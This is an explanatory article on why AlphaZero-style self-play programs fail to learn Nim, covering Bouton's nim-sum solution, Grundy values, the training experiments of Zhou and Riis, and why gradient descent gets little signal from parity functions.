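# Why self-play learners fail at Nim and other impartial games with simple exact solutions

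## Nim, its exact solution, and how a self-play program learns

Nim is a two-player game played with heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter on the table wins. Bouton (1901) gave a complete solution in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory*, showing how to find a winning move with binary arithmetic. The arithmetic is simple enough that Westinghouse exhibited a Nim-playing machine at the New York World's Fair in 1940, and few visitors beat it.

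A self-play learner is a program that starts from the rules of a game and makes its own training data by playing against itself. The best-known one is AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero went from random play to a superhuman level at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours.

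Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained a program built like AlphaZero on Nim, which looks trivial next to those games. The program coped with five heaps, but on seven its networks did little better than chance. The failure could come from the function that the network has to learn, the network itself, the labels it trains on, or the search that uses it. Researchers have evidence on each of these but don't fully agree about the cause.

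### Winning and losing positions

Every Nim position is either winning or losing for the player about to move. It is winning if at least one legal move leads to a losing position, and losing if no move does. The empty board is losing, since the opponent has just taken the last counter. Everything else follows by working backwards from there. A single heap is winning, because the player can take all of it. Two equal heaps are losing, because the opponent can copy every move on the other heap and will always have a reply. (Game theorists write N-position for a winning position and P-position for a losing one, after the "next" and the "previous" player.)

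Working backwards through a whole board is slow because each added heap multiplies the number of positions. The smallest board that Zhou and Riis used has heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, written [1,3,5,7,9]. The heap of 9 can have anywhere from 0 to 9 counters left, which is 10 possibilities, and counting the other heaps the same way gives 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 positions. Adding heaps of 11 and 13 raises the count to 645,120. Bouton found a method that doesn't require working through all these positions.

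### The nim-sum and why it works

Write each heap size in binary, one under another, and count the 1s in each column. The nim-sum has a 1 in every column where the count is odd and a 0 where the count is even. This amounts to binary addition without carrying. Programmers know it as bitwise XOR, and its symbol is ⊕. For [1,3,5,7,9] it goes like this:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
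| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The bottom row is 1001, or 9. A quicker way to get this is to notice that 1 ⊕ 3 and 5 ⊕ 7 both equal 2, so the first four heaps cancel and only the 9 is left.

Bouton's theorem is that a position is losing exactly when its nim-sum is zero. The proof has two steps.

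Every move from a position with nim-sum zero makes the nim-sum nonzero. A player must remove at least one counter from a single heap, which reduces that heap from $x$ counters to some smaller number $y$. The other heaps don't change, so the nim-sum goes from 0 to $x \oplus y$, which is nonzero because $x$ and $y$ are different.

From any position with a nonzero nim-sum, some move makes the nim-sum zero. Let $s$ be the nim-sum. The column of its leftmost 1 contains an odd number of 1s, so at least one heap has a 1 there. If that heap has size $x$, replacing it with $x \oplus s$ changes this 1 to a 0 and leaves the digits to its left unchanged. The new size is therefore smaller than $x$, whatever happens to the digits on the right, so the move is legal. The new nim-sum is $s \oplus s = 0$.

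A player who leaves a nim-sum of zero once can therefore do so on every later turn, and the opponent never can. The counters eventually run out, and the empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player leaving zeros takes the last counter.

Bouton illustrates the second step with heaps of 9, 5 and 12, which have a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent takes two counters from the 9, leaving 7, 5 and 12, the reply is to take ten from the 12, leaving 2, because 7 ⊕ 5 = 2. Bouton writes out the proof for three heaps and says that the extension to any number of heaps is too direct to need writing out.

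On [1,3,5,7,9] the nim-sum is 9, and its leftmost 1 is in the 8s column, where only the heap of 9 also has a 1. The only winning move of the 25 legal ones is therefore to replace 9 with 9 ⊕ 9 = 0 by taking the whole heap. Adding a heap of 11 changes the nim-sum to 9 ⊕ 11 = 2, and the player can then win by taking two counters from the heap of 3, the heap of 7 or the heap of 11. When the nim-sum is not zero, there is one winning move for each heap with a 1 in the same column as the nim-sum's leftmost 1, so the number of winning moves is odd and never exceeds the number of heaps.

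The whole solver fits in a few lines of Python:

```
s = 0
for x in heaps:
    s = s ^ x
for i, x in enumerate(heaps, 1):
    if (x ^ s) < x:
        print("cut heap", i, "to", x ^ s)
```

If it prints nothing, the position is lost against a perfect opponent. The running time is proportional to the number of heaps. A solver like this is an oracle, meaning it gives the optimal moves in any position, so a researcher can grade every move a learner makes. Chess has such an oracle only for endgames with about seven pieces or fewer, where precomputed tables hold the exact answers.

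Losing positions are rare. Of the 680 ways to choose three heaps of 1 to 15 counters, Bouton lists 35 with a nim-sum of zero. On [1,3,5,7,9], exactly a tenth of the positions are losing. The first four heaps have 384 possible combinations of sizes, and their nim-sum never exceeds 7, so for each combination exactly one of the last heap's ten possible sizes (0 to 9) makes the overall nim-sum zero. A program that calls every position on this board winning is therefore right for 90% of them, and a network's reported accuracy at telling winning positions from losing ones is worth comparing with that figure.

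In a common variant, the player who takes the last counter loses. The strategy is the same until the usual move would leave only heaps of one. The player should then leave an odd number of these heaps instead of an even number. Zhou and Riis use the ordinary rule in their learning experiments.

Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of a column, meaning whether the column has an odd or even number of 1s. To play Nim perfectly on every board, a network has to compute these parities in some form, and neural networks often learn parity badly from examples.

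### Grundy values and other impartial games

Nim is an impartial game, which means that both players have the same legal moves from every position. Chess and Go are partisan games, in which the legal moves depend on whose turn it is. In chess, for example, White may not move a black pawn. Every position in an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, provided that the game must end and the last player able to move wins.

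The size of the matching heap is the position's Grundy value. This value is the smallest of the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, … that is not the Grundy value of any position reachable in one move. A position with no moves therefore has value 0. A position is losing exactly when its value is 0.

*Games as Recursive Coalgebras* (Hora, 2025) discusses a game that makes a good small example. It has one heap, from which a player may take one, two or three counters.

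- With 0 counters there are no moves, so the value is 0.
- With 1 counter the only move leads to value 0, so the smallest missing number is 1.
- With 2 counters the moves lead to values 0 and 1, so the value is 2.
- With 3 counters the moves lead to 0, 1 and 2, so the value is 3.
- With 4 counters the moves lead to 1, 2 and 3. Zero is missing, so the value is 0 and the position is losing.

After that the pattern repeats, so the losing positions are the multiples of 4. In an ordinary Nim heap of $n$ counters, the moves lead to every value from 0 to $n-1$, so the heap's value is $n$.

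Grundy values are useful when several games are played side by side and a player must move in exactly one of them, because, as Hora points out, knowing who would win each game alone isn't enough. For example, a take-one-two-or-three heap of 7 counters (value 3) and a Nim heap of 3 are each winning for the player to move, but the two together are losing. If the Nim heap has 5 counters instead, the pair is winning. The Grundy value of a combination is the nim-sum of the values of its parts. For the second pair this is 3 ⊕ 5 = 6, and the winning move cuts the Nim heap from 5 to 3. Bouton's theorem is the special case in which every part is a Nim heap.

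Roland Sprague and Patrick Grundy discovered this independently in the 1930s, and it is now called the Sprague-Grundy theorem. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, explains that "equivalent" in the theorem means that replacing a position with its Nim heap in any combination of impartial games doesn't change which player wins.

The theorem guarantees that the Grundy value exists but gives no fast way to compute it. Applying the smallest-missing-number rule requires the values of all the positions further down, and many games have far too many of them. In Node Kayles, for example, players take turns choosing a point in a network of points and lines, and each choice removes that point and all its neighbours. Zhou and Riis list it among the PSPACE-complete games, which means that deciding who wins is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable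 (polynomial) amount of memory. A fast general method would exist only if the complexity classes P and PSPACE were the same. In Chomp, players bite corners off a bar of chocolate and try to avoid the poisoned square. A short argument shows that the first player can always win on any rectangle larger than one square, but it doesn't identify any winning moves.

Zhou and Riis argue that the trouble their program had with Nim extends naturally to impartial games as a class. Their most concrete support comes from Sprouts, a pencil-and-paper game about joining dots with curves. Although Sprouts looks quite different from Nim, a starting position made of $n$ isolated copies of a certain figure, each with Grundy value 3, plays exactly like Nim with $n$ heaps of three. Riis, writing alone, is more cautious, noting that not every impartial game contains a long nim-sum and that in some the hard part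 is finding the values of the components. A program that had mastered Nim would still have to learn to find those values. Failure at Nim also doesn't rule out playing well in an impartial game whose positions never split into many independent pieces.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero consists of a neural network and a tree search. The network is a function with many adjustable weights that takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs, which most writers treat as two networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, called the move's prior. The value network estimates how the game will end for the player about to move, as a number $v$ between −1 and 1, where 1 means a certain win. The tree search uses both outputs to look ahead.

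Training repeats the following steps.

1. Begin with random weights, so that the priors and values are noise.
2. Play a game of the program against itself. At every turn, run a tree search from the current position and choose the move according to how often the search visited it.
3. At the end of the game, record the result $z$: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw (Nim has none).
4. For each position in the game, keep the search's visit proportions and the result, as seen by the player who was about to move there.
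5. Adjust the weights so that the network's outputs come closer to those records. Then go back to step 2 with the new weights.

Silver and colleagues ran this loop for nine hours on chess, producing 44 million games, and for 34 hours on Go, producing 21 million. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games.

The search in step 2 runs many simulations, 800 per move in AlphaZero's training. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one line of play until it reaches the end of the game or a position the search has not examined before. Its value is the true result if the game is over, and the value network's estimate otherwise. The search passes this value back along the line, switching its sign at every turn because one player's win is the other's loss. For each move on the line, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value.

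On the way down the program needs a rule for choosing which move to follow. At position $s$ it takes the move $a$ for which this sum is largest:

$$Q(s,a) + c \, P(s,a) \, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value returned by earlier simulations through move $a$. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus, in which $P(s,a)$ is the move's prior and $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have taken it. The sum under the root counts the visits to all available moves $b$, and the constant $c$ sets the weight of exploration relative to the average value. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it and grows slowly as the search visits other moves.

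The bonus is proportional to the prior, so the prior strongly affects how soon the search tries a move. Suppose $c = 1$ and a position has had 100 visits, so that the square root of the visit count is 10. An untried move with a prior of 0.1 has a bonus of 1, which is large on a scale where average values run from −1 to 1, and the search will soon try it. An untried move with a prior of 0.001 has a bonus of only 0.01, which would reach 1 only after a million visits to the position.

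DeepMind tuned $c$ by experiment. Zhou and Riis tried 1, 1.5, 2 and 3 on Nim, with poor results, and then took over a formula from MuZero, a later DeepMind program, in which $c$ grows with the number of visits:

$$c = 0.25 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + 19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

For the first few hundred visits this stays close to a quarter. After four million visits it is about 5.6.

To keep the games varied, the program also adds noise to the priors at the current position during training. In Zhou and Riis's version, each prior is 75% network output and 25% random noise, so the search occasionally tries a move that the network had nearly ruled out. They turn the noise off when they test the trained program.

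When the simulations are over, the program turns the visit counts into a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each move. It raises every move's count to the power $1/\tau$, then divides each result by the total for all the moves, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The number $\tau$, called the temperature, controls how random the choice of move is. With $\tau = 1$, the program picks each move with probability proportional to its visit count, and as $\tau$ goes to 0, it plays the most visited move. Zhou and Riis use $\tau = 1$ for the first three moves of a training game and have the program play the most visited move after that.

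Those probabilities $\pi$ are the training target for the policy network, and the game result $z$ is the target for the value network. Step 5 adjusts the weights to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log P(s,a)$$

along with a small penalty on large weights. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the result. The other term is smallest when the priors equal the search probabilities. Neither target comes from an oracle. The search probabilities are only as good as the search, and $z$ records who won that particular game, which early in training says little about who should have won.

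Self-play can still improve the network because a search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. Near the end of a game, the simulations reach finished positions and collect true results, so the network's estimates become accurate there first. Later searches use those estimates when they reach such positions from earlier in the game, and the accuracy spreads back towards the opening. In the middle of a game, the search has to rely on imperfect values. Silver and colleagues suggest that this does little harm because the search averages over many positions and the network's errors tend to cancel. Averaging only helps, however, if the estimates contain some correct information. If they were pure noise, the averages would be about the same for every move, and the search would have little besides the priors to guide it. Zhou and Riis describe the training process as a positive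 feedback loop and argue that it breaks down in Nim.

By the end of 2018 this loop, with almost the same settings for every game, had won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against the chess program Stockfish. Silver, Hubert and colleagues saw this as a step towards "a general game-playing system that can learn to master any game" in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Few people would have expected the loop to fail at five-heap Nim, which has 3,840 positions, no draws and a perfect strategy that fits in a few lines of code.

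## What happened when an AlphaZero-style program was trained on Nim

Harvey Friedman, a mathematical logician, proposed Nim as a test for AI in September 2017, a few months before AlphaZero appeared. Deep learning programs had recently overtaken the best human Go players. In *AI Challenge*, a post to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Friedman (2017) asked whether a computer could work out perfect play at Nim without being given the strategy. A program that played less than perfectly would lose badly, because people already know how to win.

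Friedman wasn't sure how much to give the computer at the start. Friedman thought it should know what a game tree is, but probably shouldn't get a huge collection of games in which one side plays perfectly, since a mathematician discovering the strategy wouldn't have one. Friedman suggested warming up with two games that should be easy for a computer. One was Nim with two heaps, where the winning strategy is to keep making the heaps equal. In the other, players take one or two counters from a single heap, and the winning strategy is to keep leaving a multiple of three. Friedman was more interested in how a program would learn to play. Programs had found their own ways of playing checkers, chess and Go, better than the human ones, and Friedman wondered "what kind of things force AI to do the way we do them?"

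Joe Shipman, another contributor to the list, replied the same day, explaining why he thought Nim was a superb test. Mossakowski (2017), in a reply also titled *AI Challenge*, quotes Shipman's description of correct play as depending on "a global criterion that is very sensitive to any local variation". Taking one counter from a heap always changes the nim-sum, however many other heaps there are. Shipman also wanted dozens or hundreds of heaps, so that the computer couldn't search every position or try every simple rule. The heap sizes shouldn't be in plain binary, which would give away part of the solution, but could be in unary, for example, where five marks stand for a heap of five. A person who knows the strategy would still find such positions easy.

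Friedman later suggested, in *Regarding Deep Learning/NIM*, starting with small boards and adding heaps to see where perfect play stops. Zhou and Riis ran an experiment much like this. They first posted it in 2022 and published the final version in the journal *Machine Learning* in January 2026. Their largest board has seven heaps, far fewer than Shipman had in mind.

### The boards and the program

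The five-heap board is [1,3,5,7,9]. The six-heap board adds a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board adds another of 13.

| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Legal first moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Length of the network's input | 29 | 41 | 55 |
| Average moves in a random game | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Search simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |

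The network's input is in unary, as Shipman wanted. Each counter on the starting board has its own place in a string of numbers. That place holds a 1 while the counter is on the board and a 0 once a player has removed it. A −1 separates each heap from the next, so the five-heap board needs 25 places for counters and four for separators.

Zhou and Riis used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads its input one item at a time and updates an internal memory as it goes. This choice favours the learner, because an LSTM can in principle compute the parity of a string of any length by storing one bit and flipping it at every 1. The LSTM layer had 128 units and fed a policy output and a value output. Adding more layers made the results worse and often destabilised the training.

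Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero because existing packages didn't let them compare the policy network's top-rated moves with the nim-sum during training. The program collected 100 self-play games to update the networks, and the published curves run for about 500 training iterations. Zhou and Riis don't give a total number of games, but if every iteration used 100 new ones, the program played about 50,000 on each board.

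The larger boards also got more simulations per turn, to rule out a shallow search as the cause of a poor result. But the increase only kept pace with the number of legal first moves, so all three boards got about two simulations for each first move. That ratio can be enough, since AlphaZero's 800 simulations per turn in Go are also only about two for each of the 361 points on an empty board. But AlphaZero's policy network learned to concentrate those simulations on a few good moves, and a search that has to spread two simulations over each of 49 moves can't look far ahead.

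### Ratings, moves and evaluations

The first measure was playing strength, which Zhou and Riis tracked with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, then A's expected score is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%, and a 200-point lead raises this to about 76%. When A wins, A's rating goes up by $K(1 - E_A)$. The constant $K$ is 32 for a player with fewer than 20 games and 16 after that, so a new player gains 16 points for beating an equally rated opponent.

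Zhou and Riis had no rated Nim player to compare the program with, so they rated it against its own earlier versions. After each iteration they saved the current version, gave it a starting rating of 1,000 and matched it against every previously saved version. Over 500 iterations this takes nearly 125,000 games even if each pair meets only once, more than twice the estimated number of training games. The seven-heap run took about 200 hours.

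The rating climbed quickly from the start on five heaps and more slowly on six. On seven, it rose for much of the run but stagnated after about 420 iterations.

Zhou and Riis measured how often the policy network's highest-prior move was a winning one, and compared the result with a random policy. The comparison matters because guessing can do quite well in some positions, those with several winning moves and few legal ones. Guessing does badly from the starting position, where 1 of the 25 moves wins on five heaps, 3 of 36 on six and 3 of 49 on seven. The trained policy was far better than random on five heaps, but its advantage shrank as the board grew and was almost gone on seven.

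Zhou and Riis counted the value network as correct if it gave a positive number for a winning position and a negative number for a losing one. They tested it on all 3,840 positions on the five-heap board and on 10,000 randomly sampled positions on each of the larger boards. Accuracy reached 90% on five heaps and passed 60% on six, but hovered around 50% on seven, which they describe as random guessing.

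Over the same period, the networks fitted their training targets increasingly well. But those targets come from self-play rather than Nim's exact solution, so a network can match them closely and still be wrong about Nim.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery to explain how the rating can rise while the networks remain this inaccurate. A champion gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, while an expert chooses an optimal move in every position that can legally arise. Game theorists similarly call a game weakly solved if they have a winning or drawing strategy from the start, and strongly solved if they have one for every position.

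A champion needs to play far fewer positions correctly, because its own moves limit which ones can arise. For example, a champion that always moves first on [1,3,5,7,9] can take the whole heap of nine, which rules out nine tenths of the game's positions.

Zhou and Riis give a more extreme example, a board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. Suppose there are 100 single counters. The first player wins by taking the heap of two. Every later move removes a single counter, so neither player has a real choice, and the first player takes the last one. A program that moves first can therefore become a champion by memorising one move.

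To be an expert on the same board, the program also has to handle positions in which the heap of two remains but players have removed some of the single counters. The right move is to take both counters from the heap of two if the number of single counters left is even, and one if it is odd, so the program has to compute the parity of up to 100 bits. The board has $3 \times 2^{100}$ positions, about 4 followed by 30 zeros, which is far too many to memorise. Zhou and Riis don't expect a champion on this board to become an expert as well. They suspect that in some other games a player can't be a champion without being an expert, because the winning side can't restrict the opponent enough, but they have no proof.

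Elo ratings are a better test of whether a program is a champion than of whether it is an expert, but they don't fully test either. A champion has to beat any opponent, and these ratings only compare a program with its own earlier versions. All the games also start from the same board. Evaluation games involve no deliberate randomness, so two saved versions will tend to repeat the same game whenever the same version moves first. Their match then covers only one or two of an enormous number of possible lines of play.

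A rough calculation shows that a program's rating can rise even if it learns very little. If one version plays the seven-heap board perfectly once six or fewer counters are left, and at random before that, and its successor does the same from eight counters, the successor's rating will rise. It will win most of the games in which seven or eight counters are left at some point, because only it plays those positions perfectly. Yet only 1,350 of the 645,120 positions have six or fewer counters, and 4,389 have eight or fewer. The share of positions mastered has risen from 0.2% to 0.7%, which would hardly show in an accuracy test on randomly drawn positions.

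Something like this probably happened with seven heaps, because the search is most reliable near the end of a game. Zhou and Riis similarly suggest that the policy network gave the search just enough guidance to win some games.

The plateau at 420 iterations is also hard to interpret on its own, because the ratings of perfect players would stop rising too. All three starting boards are winning for the first player, so two perfect players would each win the games they started. Only the comparison with the nim-sum shows that this program had stalled far short of perfect play. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis makes the general point that impressive performance alone doesn't prove that a system has learned the underlying principle.

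### What the value network's accuracy is worth

The 90% score on five heaps is no better than the score from calling every position winning. The comparison with this baseline is even worse on the larger boards. Zhou and Riis compare their figures only with a coin flip, so the count of winning positions is worth extending to those boards.

The four smallest heaps have 384 possible combinations of sizes, 48 for each nim-sum from 0 to 7. They divide evenly because the heap that starts with seven can have any size from 0 to 7, and whatever the sizes of the other three heaps, each of those eight sizes gives a different nim-sum.

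A position is losing when the nim-sum of the larger heaps equals that of the four small ones. This requires the larger heaps to have a nim-sum of 7 or less, which means that an even number of them contain eight or more counters. For each such arrangement of the larger heaps, 48 of the 384 combinations of small heaps have the same nim-sum. The remaining step is to count these arrangements on the two bigger boards.

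- With six heaps, the heaps of 9 and 11 must both be below eight (8 × 8 = 64 ways) or both be at eight or more (2 × 4 = 8 ways). That makes 72 possibilities and 72 × 48 = 3,456 losing positions.
- With seven heaps, either none of the three larger heaps is at eight or more (8 × 8 × 8 = 512 ways) or exactly two are (64 + 96 + 192 = 352 ways). That makes 864 possibilities and 864 × 48 = 41,472 losing positions.

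| Heaps | Losing positions | Share of all positions | Score for always answering "winning" | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 384 | 10.0% | 90.0% | about 90% |
| 6 | 3,456 | 7.5% | 92.5% | above 60% |
| 7 | 41,472 | 6.4% | 93.6% | about 50% |

The last two rows are comparable only if every position on the board was equally likely to be in the sample. Zhou and Riis don't explain how they drew their 10,000 positions, which could have come from random heap sizes or from games. This matters because a much larger share of positions are losing in well-played games. If one player always makes the winning move, the opponent faces a losing position on every turn, so about half of the positions in the game are losing.

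This uncertainty matters little for the seven-heap result. If the positions were drawn uniformly, 93.6% of the sample was winning. An overall accuracy of 50% then means the network was right on between 47% and 53% of the winning positions, depending on how it did on the few losing ones, which is about as good as random guessing. If the sample was half winning and half losing, random guessing or always giving the same answer would also score 50%. In either case, the signs of the value estimates were close to useless for telling winning positions from losing ones.

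The training labels probably explain why the network did so much worse than the constant answer "winning". Each label is the game's result for the player about to move, so about half of the labels in every game are losses. The network therefore trains on a roughly even mix of wins and losses, although few positions on the full board are losing. If it can't distinguish winning positions from losing ones, its squared error is smallest when it outputs a number near zero everywhere, and whether that number falls just above or just below zero is more or less arbitrary. The seven-heap network's estimates after its preferred opening moves were in fact almost exactly zero.

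By the same argument, the five-heap value network probably learned something. Half of its training examples were losses, so training would not obviously lead it to label every position as winning, and the policy network on the same board had clearly learned something. But 90% overall accuracy doesn't establish this. The value network was right on at least 89% of the winning positions, but it could have been right on all of the losing ones or none of them. Separate accuracies for winning and losing positions would settle the question.

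Sign accuracy can also understate how useful a value network is. The search chooses a move by comparing the resulting positions, so estimates with the wrong sign are still useful if they rank those positions correctly. This might matter with six heaps, where the value network's accuracy was mediocre but both networks got the starting position right. It is less likely to matter with seven heaps, because the policy network learns from the search, and usefully ordered values should have led it to prefer winning moves.

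### The objection that the training runs were small

Zhou and Riis trained one kind of network, with one fairly small layer, and ran the simulations on eight processors. They acknowledge that a poor result from a reimplementation doesn't show that the original method is flawed, and that a full study would cover many more architectures and training schedules. They also point out that the order of the heaps doesn't matter in Nim, but their LSTM processes the heaps in a fixed order and has to learn that the order is irrelevant. A network designed to be unaffected by heap order might learn faster.

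They also didn't test Gumbel AlphaZero, a later variant whose training step is designed to improve the policy consistently. They doubt that it would help on large boards, because its targets rely on the value network's estimates, which were no better than guesses. That seems reasonable for a program whose value network is already guessing, but it leaves open whether a better training step would have prevented the problem.

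The most obvious objection is that the program played too few training games. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games for chess, nearly 900 times the estimated 50,000 here. But Nim is a much simpler game, and Zhou and Riis found the failure on seven heaps remarkable partly because the board is small enough for training to visit most positions several times, if it explores them fully.

The estimated number of games makes this less remarkable. At the average length of a random game, 50,000 games on the five-heap board contain about 500,000 positions, or 130 for every possible position. The ratio is about 14 on six heaps and only 1.2 on seven. Since every game passes through the opening and many share the same endgames, a large part of the seven-heap board probably never came up. So as accuracy falls from five heaps to seven, the board grows and the amount of training per possible position also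 drops about a hundredfold. A network could do well on five heaps by memorising positions, but it would have to generalise to do well on seven.

Giving the seven-heap board the same coverage would take about five million games. That is a lot for a university group but only about an eighth of what AlphaZero used for chess. Nobody can tell from these runs what would happen with that many games.

Zhou and Riis reply that they wanted to diagnose a difficulty, not to prove that AlphaZero-style programs cannot master Nim. They report that changing the settings made little difference. They argue that because the number of possible settings is unlimited, a critic can always say that a result might fail at values nobody tested, and that scientists who took such objections seriously could never accept a law like $F = ma$. They also point to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that closely follows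 AlphaZero and has had far more training. Its policy network preferred a losing move in a chess position built to imitate Nim.

The comparison with $F = ma$ isn't very convincing. Physicists have tested that law over an enormous range, whereas the objection here concerns a single setting, the amount of training, which DeepMind is known to have set hundreds of times higher. Flat rating curves like those for seven heaps usually suggest that more training won't help much, but they don't settle the matter either. In separate experiments, Zhou and Riis observed that their LSTMs learned Nim-like functions in sudden steps, and a network that learns this way can look stuck until shortly before it succeeds.

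In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) recalls that the results sparked debate among AI researchers when they came out, and concedes that the early claims were based on experiments and lacked a rigorous theory. Queen Mary University of London now presents the work as suggesting that impartial games often need analytic representations and that pattern learning falls short. The training runs alone show only that one modest AlphaZero-style learner became less accurate as the board grew, and that on seven heaps it ended up with almost no usable knowledge of the game, which a short program can play perfectly.

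Zhou and Riis had predicted trouble on boards with 50 or more heaps, where each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of 50 or more bits, but they hadn't expected the program to fail at seven. In the 2022 version of their paper, they wrote that parity couldn't be the problem at seven heaps, since their networks had learned the parity of seven bits without much difficulty. That reasoning applies to a network that receives the heap sizes in binary. In unary, the last digit of the nim-sum is the parity of all the counters on the board, and the seven-heap game starts with 49 of them.

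## Why gradient descent gets so little signal from parity

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the average error on a batch of examples, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the examples affect the weights only through it. When the task is to find the parity of an unknown selection of bits from a long string, the gradient is almost the same whichever bits are selected, so it carries very little information about the selection.

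Researchers have proved several versions of this result since the 1990s, and Zhou and Riis consider parity the main reason their program struggled. But the proofs are about long strings, so they may not apply to a board as small as seven heaps.

### A board where choosing a move means computing a parity

Choosing a move in Nim can amount to computing a parity. Zhou and Riis give the example of a board with one heap of two counters and many heaps of one. While the heap of two remains, it is the only heap with a 1 in the 2s column, so the nim-sum's leftmost 1 is in that column and the only winning move is in that heap. The move takes both counters if the number of single counters left is even, and one if it is odd.

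Every string of $m$ bits occurs as a position on this board, so a policy network whose top move is right in all of these positions has computed the parity of every such string. While the heap of two is still there, the nim-sum is never zero, so the value network can always answer "winning". After a move that reduces this heap to one counter or none, the position is losing exactly when the total number of counters is even. The value network must then compute a parity too, so looking one move ahead doesn't avoid the problem.

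### Statistical neutrality

*Parity* (Thornton, 1995) attributes the difficulty to statistical neutrality, meaning that no single input value makes any output more likely than chance. The table compares the parity of three bits (1 if the number of 1s is odd) with their majority (1 if at least two are 1).

| Bits | Parity | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 |
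| 100 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 |

If the first bit is 1, only the last four rows remain. The parity is 1 in two of them, so knowing this bit doesn't help. The majority is 1 in three of them, so guessing that the majority matches the known bit is right 75% of the time. Knowing two bits doesn't help with parity either, because it still depends on the third. But if both known bits are 1, the majority must be 1.

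Counting material in chess is more like taking a majority than computing parity. A player who is a queen ahead on the visible part of the board is probably winning, even if one corner is hidden. Zhou and Riis point out that a partly covered chess or Go board usually still gives some indication of who is ahead, while covering a small part of an impartial game can remove every clue.

On real Nim boards, seeing only some of the heaps can help predict whether a position is winning, depending on which heaps are visible. Suppose the heaps start at [1,3,5,7,9] and all positions are equally likely. If the heap that starts with nine is hidden, the chance that the position is winning is 90% whatever the other four contain. But if that heap is visible and holds eight or nine counters, the position must be winning, because no other heap can have a 1 in the 8s column. A network can learn regularities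 like this without computing any parities.

Thornton also trained networks to compute the parity of four-bit strings, using 15 of the 16 possible strings and backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients. The networks had between 3 and 80 hidden units. For each size, Thornton collected 20 runs in which the network fitted the training cases almost perfectly. On the missing case, these networks tended to do much worse than chance.

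This happens because leaving out a case creates misleading correlations. Suppose the missing string is 1111, whose parity is even. Of the seven remaining strings that start with 1, four are odd and three are even, and the same is true for each of the other bits. A learner that relies on these correlations will call 1111 odd. The test is harsh, since 15 cases don't logically determine the sixteenth. But a network that guessed would be right about half the time, so the consistent errors suggest that training followed correlations with individual bits.

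### How little the gradient depends on the target

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) quantifies how little signal gradient descent gets from parity. The inputs are uniformly random strings of $d$ bits. One of the $2^d$ possible subsets of bit positions is chosen at random and kept secret, and each input's label is the parity of its bits in that subset.

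Write the labels as +1 and −1, and let $h(x)$ be the correct label for input $x$ and $p(x)$ the network's output. If the error is $\frac{1}{2}(p(x) - h(x))^2$, the gradient averaged over all inputs is

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)\,\nabla p(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h(x)\,\nabla p(x)\,]$$

where $\nabla p(x)$ lists how much the output changes with each weight. The first term doesn't involve the labels. Everything the gradient reveals about the secret subset is in the second term, which measures how well the labels correlate with these changes.

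Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. Geometrically, the $2^d$ parities are like $2^d$ directions at right angles to each other. The response of the output to one particular weight is a single function of the input, and it can't point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to no more than its own average square. The average squared correlation with a parity is therefore at most $1/2^d$ of that amount. Adding this up over all the weights gives

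$$\text{variance of the gradient across targets} \le \frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

where $G^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared size of $\nabla p(x)$. The argument doesn't depend on how the network is built, so making it deeper or wider doesn't help.

The variance is a squared quantity, so the gradient typically differs between targets by at most about $G/2^{d/2}$. This is $G/32$ for 10 bits and about $G/33{,}000$ for 30. In practice, a program estimates the gradient from a batch of random examples, which adds sampling noise with a variance of roughly $G^2$ divided by the number of examples. The signal is about as large as the noise only when the batch has around $2^d$ examples, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and a billion for 30.

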